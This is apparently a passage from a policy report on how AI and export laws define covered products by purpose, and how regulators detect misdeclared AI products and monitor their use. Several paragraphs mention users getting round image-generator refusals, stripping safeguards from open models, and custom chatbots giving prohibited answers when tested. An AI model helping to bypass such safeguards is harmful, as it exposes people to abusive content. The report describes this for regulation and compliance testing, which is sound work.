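The encryption rule is unusual, because a main-purpose test usually doesn't cover a general product. Suppose 40% of requests to the assistant are for emails, 30% for spreadsheets, 25% for general information and 5% for help with job applicants. Hiring is plainly not the main purpose, so a main-purpose test for hiring tools would not cover the assistant. But all of the requests involve processing information, so a rule that describes the purpose that broadly will cover it.

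### Exemptions for a sole purpose

The military and research exemptions are in Article 2 of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, changed other paragraphs of that article but not these two.

Fernhill's assistant stays within the Act even if an army buys it. According to the Act's recitals, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered, although the army's own military use is not. Fernhill could get the military exemption for a separate edition sold only to armed forces for military work. That edition could be technically identical to the original, because the exemption applies to systems used "with or without modification". If the army later used it to rank applicants for civilian office jobs, that use would fall under the Act.

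Relabelling is less effective for the research exemption, because a system must be "specifically developed" for research and put into service only for that purpose. A chemist who uses the office assistant only for research can't rely on the exemption, because Fernhill developed the product for offices, but a laboratory that builds its own wrapper for its experiments can probably rely on it.

The biometric exemption covers a bank's login check that compares a customer's face with a passport photo. If the same system also searches for the face in a database of suspected fraudsters, confirming identity is no longer its sole purpose. The bank could run the two checks as separate systems, but the Commission's draft rule on combined systems might treat them as one system if both results fed into one decision about the customer.

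The fraud exemption has the opposite problem because it omits the word "sole". Read literally, it would let a lender exempt a credit-scoring product by adding a fraud alert. The better reading is that it exempts only the fraud check, since otherwise a minor feature would exempt the product's main function from the rule.

The 2026 amendment's exemption for AI that only assists users inside regulated products is also a sole-purpose test, because the new Article 6(1a) applies to systems "solely used" for such non-safety functions. The article refers to how the system is used, although the recital refers to what the provider intends it to do. Suppose a lift manufacturer builds Fernhill's assistant into its control panel to help technicians find pages in the manual. A technician who asks it whether a worn brake will last another month has arguably taken it outside the exemption. The manufacturer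 would be safer with a search tool that can only display pages.

### Primary function in encryption controls

Almost every digital product encrypts something. If export controls on encryption applied to every product that does, officials would have to regulate refrigerators and games as well as secure communications equipment.

The United States adopted its main-purpose test to avoid this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) added a provision called Note 4, which implemented a December 2009 agreement by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The note removed a product from the encryption category if its primary function was not information security, computing, communications, networking or storing information, and if its encryption only supported that primary function. The Bureau defined the primary function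 as the "obvious, or main, purpose of the item", one that does not exist to support other functions.

The Bureau had concluded that the encryption in such products was not a national security concern. It had already exempted these products from review and reporting in 2008, but they remained in the encryption category until Note 4 removed them. An exporter still has to check the rest of the control list, since software for chemical analysis, for example, might be controlled for its chemistry.

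The Bureau of Industry and Security later moved the test into the control entry and reworded it to describe what is covered instead of what is excluded. The Bureau says this did not change the scope. A product is covered if it is a computer or a digital communications or networking system, or if a primary function is information security, information storage or information processing.

Fernhill's general assistant probably meets the last description, because it mainly processes information. The engineering assistant has a better case for exclusion. The 2010 examples of excluded products include computer-aided design software "and other drafting tools", along with supply-chain software, online training and medical records. If Fernhill sold a version that only checked and annotated engineering drawings, its main purpose would probably be drafting, even with the same model and encryption. Changing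 only the product's name on the website would be less convincing, because an official who opened the product would still find a general assistant.

Avoiding control by bundling products is harder here than under most purpose tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the entry also covers encryption that supports a secondary function if a built-in component that would be controlled as a separate product performs the encryption. Fernhill therefore couldn't remove a controlled encryption tool from the entry's coverage by putting it inside drafting software.

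Being in the category has modest consequences for most office software, because it often means paperwork rather than a refused licence. The 2010 rule also let firms export less sensitive encryption products after registering with the Bureau, without waiting 30 days for a technical review.

### Companion chatbots and AI therapy

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, in force since the start of 2026, defines a companion chatbot largely by what it can do. To qualify, a chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Operators of these chatbots have duties such as keeping a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

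A general assistant that remembers past conversations and responds warmly to someone describing a divorce probably fits this definition, even if its maker never mentions companionship. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims similarly concludes that a chatbot's purpose is not the deciding factor if no exemption applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* compares the law with New York's, which also refers to remembering user history and sending unprompted messages. Fernhill might therefore help its case in New York by turning off both features, but in California it would have to make the assistant generally worse at sustaining a relationship.

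The exemptions also depend on purpose. One covers bots "used only" for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The public assistant doesn't qualify, because people use it for other things too. The original version, sold only to offices, arguably qualifies if its customers restrict its use to work.

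Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the definition may reach website chatbots and virtual assistants with harmless purposes. That depends partly on whose use counts. Suppose a shop installs a bot to answer questions about deliveries, and a lonely customer talks to it every evening. The shop keeps the exemption if only its own use counts, but loses it because of that one customer if each conversation counts.

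The second reading is more sensible, and the exemption for video games supports it. That exemption covers only a bot that is limited to replies about the game and "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The legislature could have required that customer-service bots also be unable to discuss these topics, but it didn't. Even so, a shop would be in a weaker position if it knew about the evening conversations and redesigned the bot to encourage them. A shop that adds a general "chat about anything" button to the same bot can no longer say that it uses the bot only for customer service.

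Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. It doesn't require therapy to be a product's main purpose, so a firm that adds a "therapist" mode to an office assistant can't defend it by arguing that the assistant is mainly for office work.

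An assistant is harder to classify if nobody offers it as therapy but it gives a user a six-week plan for panic attacks. The word "improve" is broad enough to describe the plan, but the definition concerns services provided for that purpose, and the law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. Fernhill's public assistant is therefore probably outside the law if Fernhill doesn't claim that it offers therapy. This gives a firm an obvious reason to call its product a "resilience coach" even if it does much the same as an "AI therapist". The firm's defence is weaker if the coach assesses users for depression and sets them a course of treatment, because the law forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it.

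### The EU ban on intimate-image systems

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit or intimate content, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban on non-consensual content covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent.

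The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendment did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament both added versions in March. Koever recalls in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that the most public scandal involved X's general chatbot, Grok, rather than a specialist "nudifier" app. Early in the year, users generated countless sexualised deepfakes with Grok, including some of children. A ban based only on intended purpose could easily have missed it.

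The legislators gave providers and deployers different tests. For a provider, the ban applies in either of two cases:

1. Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A general image generator normally falls under the second. Its ability to produce realistic bodies isn't enough to make it illegal, and the recitals expressly say that the ban should not stop providers from developing technical capabilities. A harmless purpose isn't enough to make it legal either. For most general products, legality depends on whether the safeguards are adequate for what the system can foreseeably do.

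A deployer's liability depends only on its purpose in using the system, so accidental output doesn't make it liable. If Fernhill sold its image generator without safeguards, Fernhill would break the law, but a customer could still lawfully use the generator to draw an office floor plan. A customer who bypassed good safeguards to make a fake nude image of a colleague would break the law even if Fernhill had complied.

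The text is less clear about how effective the safeguards must be. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but under the recital, measures are enough if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. The recital's examples include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Koever reports that OpenAI and Google block prompts for such images but that people can get round the blocks. That shouldn't automatically make the two companies' products illegal, because the recital requires only reasonable measures. But a provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or others report, so leaving a bypass open for months would be hard to excuse.

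Openly released models are an even harder case. Koever writes that someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is responsible for the result as a new system. This protects the original developer when the removal takes real technical work. But if a user can switch off the filter by deleting one line of code, the developer may struggle to argue that this is a significant modification. Under the recital, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, since copies that others have downloaded can't be recalled.

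Rewording a product's stated purpose does little to avoid this ban. A firm could rename its nudifier a photo editor, add 40 ordinary tools and argue that undressing people is no longer "the intended purpose", because the article uses the singular. That argument is weak, and even if it succeeded, the ban's second case would still cover the product. Prohibiting intimate images in the terms of service is one possible safeguard, but it can hardly prevent them reliably by itself.

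The firm could change the result by asking for consent, but a box marked "I have permission" would probably not be enough. Under the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, systems intended to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The firm would therefore need to hear from that person, not just from the user who uploaded the photograph.

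Fernhill rents its image model, but as the system's provider it can't assume that the supplier's filter is sufficient. It should test the filter through its own product, whose system prompt or editing tools might weaken it. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the Act uses the lower figure for small firms.

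Guidance on adequate safeguards is unfinished. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. The Commission is consulting on a separate draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the final version appears, Fernhill could leave the image generator out of its office assistant. That would put the product outside the ban, and customers who mostly want help with emails would lose little.

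## Finding products whose declared purpose is wrong

Any purpose test requires someone to establish what the product is for. Under the AI Act, the provider does this first, and a market surveillance authority may check the answer later. That authority could face thousands of products but have enough staff to examine only a few dozen closely, so it needs a way to choose them that takes little staff time.

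### The gap in the EU register

The EU database of AI systems omits products whose providers deny having any Annex III purpose, because those providers don't register them. If Fernhill sold its ranker as a "document assistant for busy teams", the ranker would not be listed. Fernhill would still register its less dangerous product, the field extractor that copies jobs and degrees from CVs, because a provider that relies on the Article 6(3) filter must register its product before release.

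The register can therefore help an authority find providers that have misread the filter, but not providers that never mention Annex III. It also gives firms a slight incentive not to declare a recruitment use, because declaring one puts them on a list that inspectors read.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to end registration for systems that use the filter. These systems pose little risk if their providers applied the filter correctly, but an authority can't check that if it doesn't know the product exists. Cooley reports that the European Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal and kept a simplified form of registration. The Council adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amending regulation's recitals call registration "crucial for effective market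 surveillance and public accountability".

The simplification still leaves authorities with less information. Providers must describe the intended purpose and name the filter condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the member states where they sell the product. An authority in Portugal can't tell from an entry whether the product is on sale there, and it has to request the provider's written assessment to see the reasons. It could request assessments in batches, for example for every recruitment tool whose provider claims the tool does only preparatory work.

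An authority has to look for unregistered products where customers do, in app stores, search advertisements, trade-fair catalogues and public tenders. Searching for phrases such as "CV screening" and "shortlist faster" will probably turn up more disguised candidate-ranking tools than checking the register. Complaints from applicants and competitors can also help. Business buyers may notice that a product is missing from the register, since the European Commission's draft guidelines encourage them to look up a claimed exemption before they buy.

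### What an authority can do under Article 80

The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out the procedure for wrongly exempted products. If an authority has "sufficient reason" to consider a product high-risk, it evaluates the product against the filter conditions and the Commission's guidelines.

If the product turns out to be high-risk, the authority must require the provider to bring it into compliance and may set a deadline. The authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states if people use the product outside the authority's territory. The provider has to correct every affected system it has made available in the Union. If the provider doesn't, the authority can restrict the product or take it off the market.

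Article 80 subjects a provider to fines if it misses the deadline for compliance or if it misclassified the product "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. A firm that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time escapes a fine under this article. To prove circumvention, an authority needs evidence of what the firm knew. An email in which Fernhill's founder suggests dropping the word "recruitment" from the website to avoid the Act would be strong evidence, while a badly reasoned assessment might only show that the firm misunderstood the rules.

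Article 80 has the same gap as the register. It covers products that a provider has classified as non-high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)", and a provider that denies any Annex III purpose has never applied that provision. The Commission's draft describes a broader power to evaluate how providers have classified AI systems, but an authority may not need to settle whether Article 80 applies. Under Article 83, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 83 Formal non-compliance*, a high-risk system without a registration or technical documentation is formally non-compliant, and an authority can restrict or prohibit it if the problem persists. A ranking product declared as something else will usually lack both, though the authority would still have to show that it is a ranking product.

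The procedure starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, but the classification rules for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, an authority can collect evidence but has no high-risk duties to enforce. The amendment also moved the cut-off for Article 111(2)'s exemption of older systems to December 2027, so an inspector should establish a product's release date before investigating its purpose.

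Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office is the sole competent authority for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Fernhill rents its model from another company, so national authorities would normally supervise its products. A national authority that suspects a model developer's own assistant can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

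### Comparing documents

The quickest check is to compare the provider's website, instructions, terms of service and sample contract. If Fernhill's terms forbid recruitment but a screenshot in its manual shows applicants' names beside scores, an inspector could spot the conflict in 15 minutes. At that speed, checking 2,000 products by hand would take 500 hours.

A provider's documents can come close to proving that a product has a high-risk purpose. If a sales page tells employers to rank applicants with the product, the authority hardly needs to examine the product itself. Documents that show no such purpose are much weaker evidence, because the provider may describe the product consistently and falsely, or save the recruitment pitch for private demonstrations. The inspector should compare the documents' language versions, save dated copies, and group products by seller in case a firm has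 split one applicant-ranking product into several tools.

Software can help authorities review product documents. *PASTA* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to compare an AI system's documentation with several laws, including the AI Act. Its results were broadly consistent with legal experts' reasoning. But the tool relies on a standard description of the system, so a firm that describes its ranker as a document assistant may get a favourable result. An authority would learn more by giving such a tool the material the firm wrote for its customers.

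A simple search can find many chatbots that appear to break a store's rules. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" in OpenAI's GPT Store brought up many chatbots with that label, although OpenAI prohibited chatbots meant for romantic companionship. It also warns that sellers can replace a banned keyword with a synonym. An authority should therefore update its search terms as sellers change theirs. Some marketplaces have no rules to compare products with. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) found that Coze and Cici had no usage guidelines for developers.

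### Reading the system prompt and the tool list

The system prompt is harder to get because outsiders can't normally see it. An authority can request it under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which cover technical information needed to check compliance. Getting the chatbot to reveal its prompt is a poor substitute because the model may omit or invent parts of it.

A prompt or tool list written for scoring and rejecting applicants shows what the provider built the product to do. The provider would find this evidence harder to explain than an ambiguous sentence on its website.

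A harmless prompt doesn't prove that the product's declared purpose is right. Fernhill could use different prompts for different customers, let customers add their own instructions, or spend a few minutes rewriting the prompt before handing it over. The authority should ask for the prompt's version history and check that the product behaves as the submitted prompt would lead it to. The AI Office can order a firm to retain data and documents, give access to its system and explain how it works. It should use the retention power first, before the firm has time to delete or change its records.

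### Testing with ordinary tasks

Next, an authority can use the product as a customer would. EU market surveillance rules allow inspectors to buy products under a cover identity, so the provider need not know which account is theirs. If they suspect that a product ranks job applicants, they could upload a job description and six invented CVs and see whether it returns a ranking.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) automated a test of this kind for custom GPTs, which users build on OpenAI's models. They searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and collected 821 chatbots in under 25 minutes. They successfully tested 782 of them.

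The model GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each chatbot, based on its name and description. GPT-4o then judged the chatbot's answers against a detailed version of OpenAI's rules on romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. A chatbot failed if it gave even one prohibited answer. Overall, 58.7% failed, including 98% of the romantic chatbots, about two thirds of the academic ones and 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones. The researchers searched for subjects where they expected violations, so these figures don't describe the store as a whole.

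The automated judge looked accurate, but it was tested on only 40 answers. It disagreed with a human annotator on one of them (97.5% agreement), so its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. Errors also add up across questions, because one bad answer is enough to fail a chatbot. If the judge wrongly condemned 2.5% of acceptable answers, and its errors were independent, it would fail about 12% of compliant chatbots after five questions each. The real rate of wrongful failures must have been lower in the cybersecurity group, where only 7.4% of chatbots failed in total.

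Rodriguez and colleagues also tried deceptive requests that used role-play or stories. When three of them independently judged a sample of the answers, their agreement was 0.826 for direct requests but only 0.126, close to chance, for deceptive ones. They used only direct requests in the main study. An authority has a further reason to use only direct requests, because if a product ranks applicants only after an elaborate trick, that is little evidence of what the provider intended.

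The most important result for classification is that most of the custom GPTs' failures also occurred in the underlying model. The researchers repeated 688 of the tests on GPT-4 without any customisation and got the same verdict in 93% of cases. GPT-4 failed on the same requests as 348 (91%) of the 382 custom GPTs that had failed in this group. In one case, a popular chatbot that its maker advertised only for searching and summarising documents wrote a complete university essay on request.

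If an authority treated that essay as proof of purpose, Fernhill's honest summariser would probably fail too, since its underlying model can also rank CVs on request. A behavioural test therefore needs a control. The inspector should give the same files to the underlying model, or to a plain assistant built on it, and look for differences. The vaguest request may be the most informative. If the inspector uploads six CVs and a job description without instructions, the plain assistant might ask what to do with them. If Fernhill's product instead returns a table of scores with the best applicant first, Fernhill probably added that behaviour.

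This evidence can disprove a specific claim. If Fernhill has told the authority that its product declines to compare applicants, and the product compares them in 28 out of 30 ordinary attempts, the statement is false regardless of what Fernhill intended. Even so, the evidence doesn't prove by itself that the classification is illegal, because the behavior might be an unintended result of a model update.

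The inspector should test the product that customers use rather than a reconstruction of it. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which evaluated reconstructed versions of organisations' chatbots, notes that these leave out some internal tools, account information and hidden policies. Its estimates of the error rate also varied with the family of model used as the judge, and even strong annotators found some answers hard to judge. An authority could use judge models from two families and have a person read every answer on which they disagree.

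The cost of testing is no longer much of an obstacle. The 782 evaluations cost $10.06 in model fees, just over a cent each, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of human review costs about $1.25. Following up was harder. When they reported the violations, OpenAI replied within five days and pointed them to a public form for reporting chatbots one at a time. Two weeks later, seven chatbots were gone from the store. An authority that can test 2,000 products in a weekend but process only ten cases a month should spend any additional money on caseworkers.

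### Inspecting customers and logs

The last check is the slowest and most intrusive. An inspector asks for the customer list, support tickets and a sample of usage logs, which may contain the personal data of applicants who have never heard of the product. This makes sense only after the earlier checks have given the inspector reason to suspect that the declared purpose is wrong.

These records can show that the provider knows its customers use the product for hiring, but the customers may have found that use themselves. A log with no hiring requests also doesn't rule out that Fernhill built the product to rank applicants. The inspector may have sampled a month with little hiring, such as August, or Fernhill may not have found a buyer yet.

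### How many flags are right

Suppose providers have declared 2,000 products to be outside the high-risk category, and 100 of those declarations are wrong. An authority screens all 2,000 products by automatically comparing each product's documents with its behaviour. The screen flags 80% of the wrongly declared products (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the correctly declared ones (its specificity).

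The screen flags 80 of the 100 products with wrong declarations. It also flags 5% of the 1,900 products with correct ones, which is 95 products. Of the 175 flags, only 80 are right, or 46%. Most flags are wrong, even though the screen sounds very accurate, because correct declarations are so much more common than wrong ones.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrong declarations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
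|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 100 | 80 | 95 | 46% |
| 95% | 95% | 100 | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 100 | 80 | 19 | 81% |
| 80% | 95% | 20 | 16 | 99 | 14% |

Raising specificity from 95% to 99% nearly doubles the share of flags that are right, while improving sensitivity barely changes it. An authority with few caseworkers should therefore tune its screen to avoid false alarms, even if it misses a few more rankers. Wrong declarations are probably rarer across all office software than among recruitment tools, so a screen that works well on recruitment tools may do badly on office software as a whole (see the last row).

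A 46% chance that a product's declaration is wrong justifies a second check but not an accusation. The authority could have someone read the system prompts of the 175 flagged products. If that check catches 90% of the wrong declarations among them and clears 90% of the correct ones, 72 products with wrong declarations and about ten with correct ones would still be flagged, so 88% of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, but both might wrongly flag a human resources handbook assistant because it constantly talks about employees and candidates.

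The first screen also misses 20 wrongly declared products among the 1,825 it passes. In practice the authority won't know this number, but it can estimate it by fully examining a random sample of the products that passed. A sample of 200 would contain about two wrong declarations on average, so the estimate would be rough, but without a sample the authority would have no basis for estimating how many the screen misses.

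### When evasion pays

A provider that is tempted to misdeclare its product can do its own arithmetic. Suppose compliance costs €30,000 and the penalty for evasion is €500,000. Evasion has an expected cost of p × €500,000, where p is the chance of being caught and fined. It costs more than compliance only if

p > 30,000 / 500,000 = 6%

The compliance figure is realistic. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, which would put the threshold between 4.8% and 8.1%. If the authority detects 72% of the wrong declarations it screens, as in the two-stage example, and fines every offender it detects, it would need to screen only about one product in twelve to reach 6%.

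A €500,000 fine is less realistic for a small firm. Article 99 caps fines for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and small firms face whichever is lower. A small firm would need a turnover of nearly €17 million before an authority could fine it that much. If Fernhill's turnover is €600,000, its maximum fine is €18,000, less than the cost of compliance.

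Fernhill would still have to comply after being caught, so the fine comes on top of the €30,000. If C is the cost of compliance and F is the fine, evasion costs more on average when

p > C / (C + F)

For the €500,000 fine, this gives 5.7%, close to the simpler result. For Fernhill's €18,000 fine, it gives 62.5%. The authority would have to screen 87% of all products to create that risk of detection, again assuming that it fines everyone it catches. Since Article 80 spares providers that made an honest mistake and correct it in time, it would take an even higher risk to deter a firm that expects to pass off a false declaration as an honest mistake.

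Fernhill may fear losing the product more than the fine. If it expects the authority to withdraw the ranker from the market, costing it €200,000 in profit on top of the €18,000 fine, the threshold falls to 14%. Customers who have built their hiring around the ranker might also leave or sue.

Large fines for a few offenders can therefore deter large providers, but small ones are more likely to respond to a high chance of detection. Automated screening makes that affordable, since testing every product costs little and only flagged products need expensive follow-up. Providers can't respond to checks they don't know about, so an authority should publish how many products it screens each year and what happened to those it caught.

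## Finding changes of use after release

People can be using a correctly classified product for different tasks a year later. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of recently opened accounts and found that, six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. This count is cumulative, so it can only rise, but other figures also show use changing. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Anthropic's assistant Claude fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months. New features also change use. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, making and analysing media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

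A check at release can't catch changes of use that happen later. Someone has to keep monitoring how the product is used, and each firm in the supply chain sees only part of that use.

### Who can see what

Suppose an employer uploads 60 CVs to Fernhill's document assistant, asks for the five strongest and interviews those five people. The developer of the underlying model receives the request and might recognise it as applicant ranking, but doesn't learn whether the employer acted on the answer or was only testing the product with old files. Fernhill knows which customer sent the request and what that customer has asked Fernhill's support staff. Only the employer, as the deployer, knows what happened to the other 55 applicants.

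Even complete transcripts may not show how people use a system's output. The conversations studied in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) could not show how people acted on the advice they got. In its June report on Claude's economic uses, Anthropic (2026) adds that the same document could be for work or a private project, so the type of output doesn't reveal its purpose. Schnurr notes that even a provider with few customers may know little about how they use its system, and finds it unclear whether the AI Act expects providers to monitor such use for modifications.

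Some arrangements leave even less to see. If Fernhill runs a model with openly published weights on its own servers, the model's developer receives no requests at all. If an employer runs such a model itself, no outside firm sees the requests. Some business contracts also require the model developer to delete each request after answering it. The developer may still be able to classify requests as they arrive, but it can't search them later when a new concern comes up.

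Staff can also use a general assistant without telling their employer. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a personal account, the employer's software records won't show it, so the deployer, normally the best-informed party, won't know. People do some work through personal accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) reports on work messages sent from accounts that are generally managed by individuals rather than institutions, but it doesn't show how many of those people had permission.

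### Measuring use without reading every conversation

In 2024 Anthropic published a paper on Clio, a tool for studying conversations without staff reading them. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights and, in a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, describes how Clio works:

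1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software converts the answers into vectors, groups similar ones into clusters and drops clusters with too few conversations or users.
3. A second language model writes a summary of each cluster.
4. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

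Clustering is good at finding uses nobody thought to look for. Fernhill might learn that customers compare tenants' applications, a use its exclusions don't mention. But clusters are a poor way to count how common each use is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% cover several topics. The cluster descriptions also tend to make uses sound worse than they are, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice".

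Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common a use is. The categories should include one for "nothing notable", because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will report problems that don't exist. Fernhill could therefore run clustering every few months to decide which uses to look for, and use a classifier to count them.

The classifier's accuracy depends on how the researchers word its questions. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, tested each question on ten public conversations. The model's labels initially matched the human ones 56% of the time, and the researchers rewrote the questions until the match was perfect. The perfect match is weak evidence of accuracy, because they revised and tested the questions on the same conversations. A classifier with an error rate of 26% could still get ten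 out of ten right on fresh conversations. Some questions worked on the public conversations, which lean towards casual and creative use, but Anthropic found that they gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

A firm can save money by screening in two stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use might disempower people, sampled 1,499,397 Claude interactions from one week in December 2025. An automatic screen selected 110,233 of them (7.35%), and software then analyzed those more closely.

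OpenAI's researchers also use automated classification. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the product's use up to July 2025. According to the HBS AI Institute, the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, and no one on the team saw what users had written.

### What the latest studies found

Health is the best-measured of the sensitive uses. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). One in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, and over 40 million people ask daily. These figures include billing and insurance questions, which would not concern a device regulator. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026 and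 found that nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. If the same proportion held for ChatGPT, such questions would make up about 1% of its messages.

Anthropic's study of personal guidance started with a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Health guidance therefore made up about 1.6% of the filtered sample. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it includes requests for general information, which Anthropic left out.

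Shao and colleagues rated the stakes of tasks in 249,834 Claude conversations from late April and early May 2026. They counted a task as high-stakes if it was irreversible or if mistakes could have severe consequences. About 24% of conversations seeking legal and financial guidance were high-stakes, compared with 12% of all conversations with a task to assess.

These categories don't match the law's. A classifier might rate ranking six applicants for a summer job as routine, even though it is an Annex III use. Drafting a contract can be high-stakes without falling under Annex III. Anthropic's career category doesn't measure use in hiring either, because someone asking whether to accept a job is a job seeker, not a recruiter. The headline figures have no category for employers screening applicants. Authorities that want a figure for this use could start with the public data from the Stanford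 study, which divides users' requests into 185 smaller groups, or with OpenAI's downloadable figures on work activities. Better still, they could ask the developers to run a classifier based on the wording of Annex III.

Most of these studies also leave out the customers who matter most for wrappers. OpenAI's Signals data exclude enterprise accounts, and OpenAI says the data probably underrepresent business use. The Stanford study covered only Claude's consumer plans, and Anthropic's pilot used no data from business or API customers.

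The timing of a sample can also distort its results. Anthropic reports that on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Medical questions become more common at weekends. Hiring is also seasonal, so Fernhill should spread its sample over the year instead of taking a single week.

### How many conversations to sample

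Suppose that 0.5% of the conversations on Fernhill's document assistant involve ranking applicants. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of them is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, Fernhill needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598

If a reviewer who reliably recognises ranking checks 598 random conversations and finds no cases of it, Fernhill can be fairly confident that the true share is below 0.5%. The sample is too small to measure the share accurately, because even if the share were 0.5%, it would contain only about three cases on average.

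A classifier can check every conversation, but it makes mistakes. Suppose 500 out of 100,000 conversations involve ranking, and the classifier finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 450 ranking conversations and 995 others, so only 31% of its flags would be correct. In total it would flag 1.4% of all conversations, and reporting that as the share involving ranking would nearly triple the true figure of 0.5%.

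Fernhill can correct for this if it knows both error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%.

When a use is rare, a small error in the classifier's estimated false-flag rate can greatly change the corrected share. The same number of flags would imply a true share of 0.05% if the false-flag rate were 1.4%, but about 1.1% if it were 0.5%. Measuring a false-flag rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 conversations that people had confirmed were harmless.

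Checking the flags directly takes less work. If a reviewer reads 300 flagged conversations and finds that 31% were flagged correctly, Fernhill can multiply 31% by the 1.445% flagged and divide by the 90% detection rate, which again gives 0.5%. With only 300 conversations read, sampling error makes the range roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. Fernhill still needs the detection rate, which it can estimate by running invented ranking requests through the classifier. Looking for missed cases among real conversations would be impractical, because only about one in 2,000 unflagged conversations is a miss.

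Reading even 300 conversations requires a legal basis and, usually, the customer's permission. Anthropic checked its automatic graders by hand on a small set of conversations that users had agreed to share. Fernhill could do the same, but customers who break its rules are probably less likely to agree.

### Accounts, complaints and incident reports

A share of 0.5% of 20,000 conversations a month could mean 100 customers who each compared two CVs once, or two employers who each sent 50 batches. Fernhill should therefore count by account as well as by conversation. A saved instruction to score every applicant, a weekly upload of dozens of similar files or a connection to a recruitment database suggests an established process. Fernhill can detect the uploads and the database connection without analysing what anyone wrote.

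*The New Shape of Search* (2026) used only the times and web domains of volunteers' visits to study how they moved between chatbots and websites. Such data keeps what people wrote private and can show a sudden change in behaviour, but it may not show what a product is being used for. For example, 60 files uploaded on a Monday morning could be CVs or invoices, so the pattern justifies little more than asking the customer about it.

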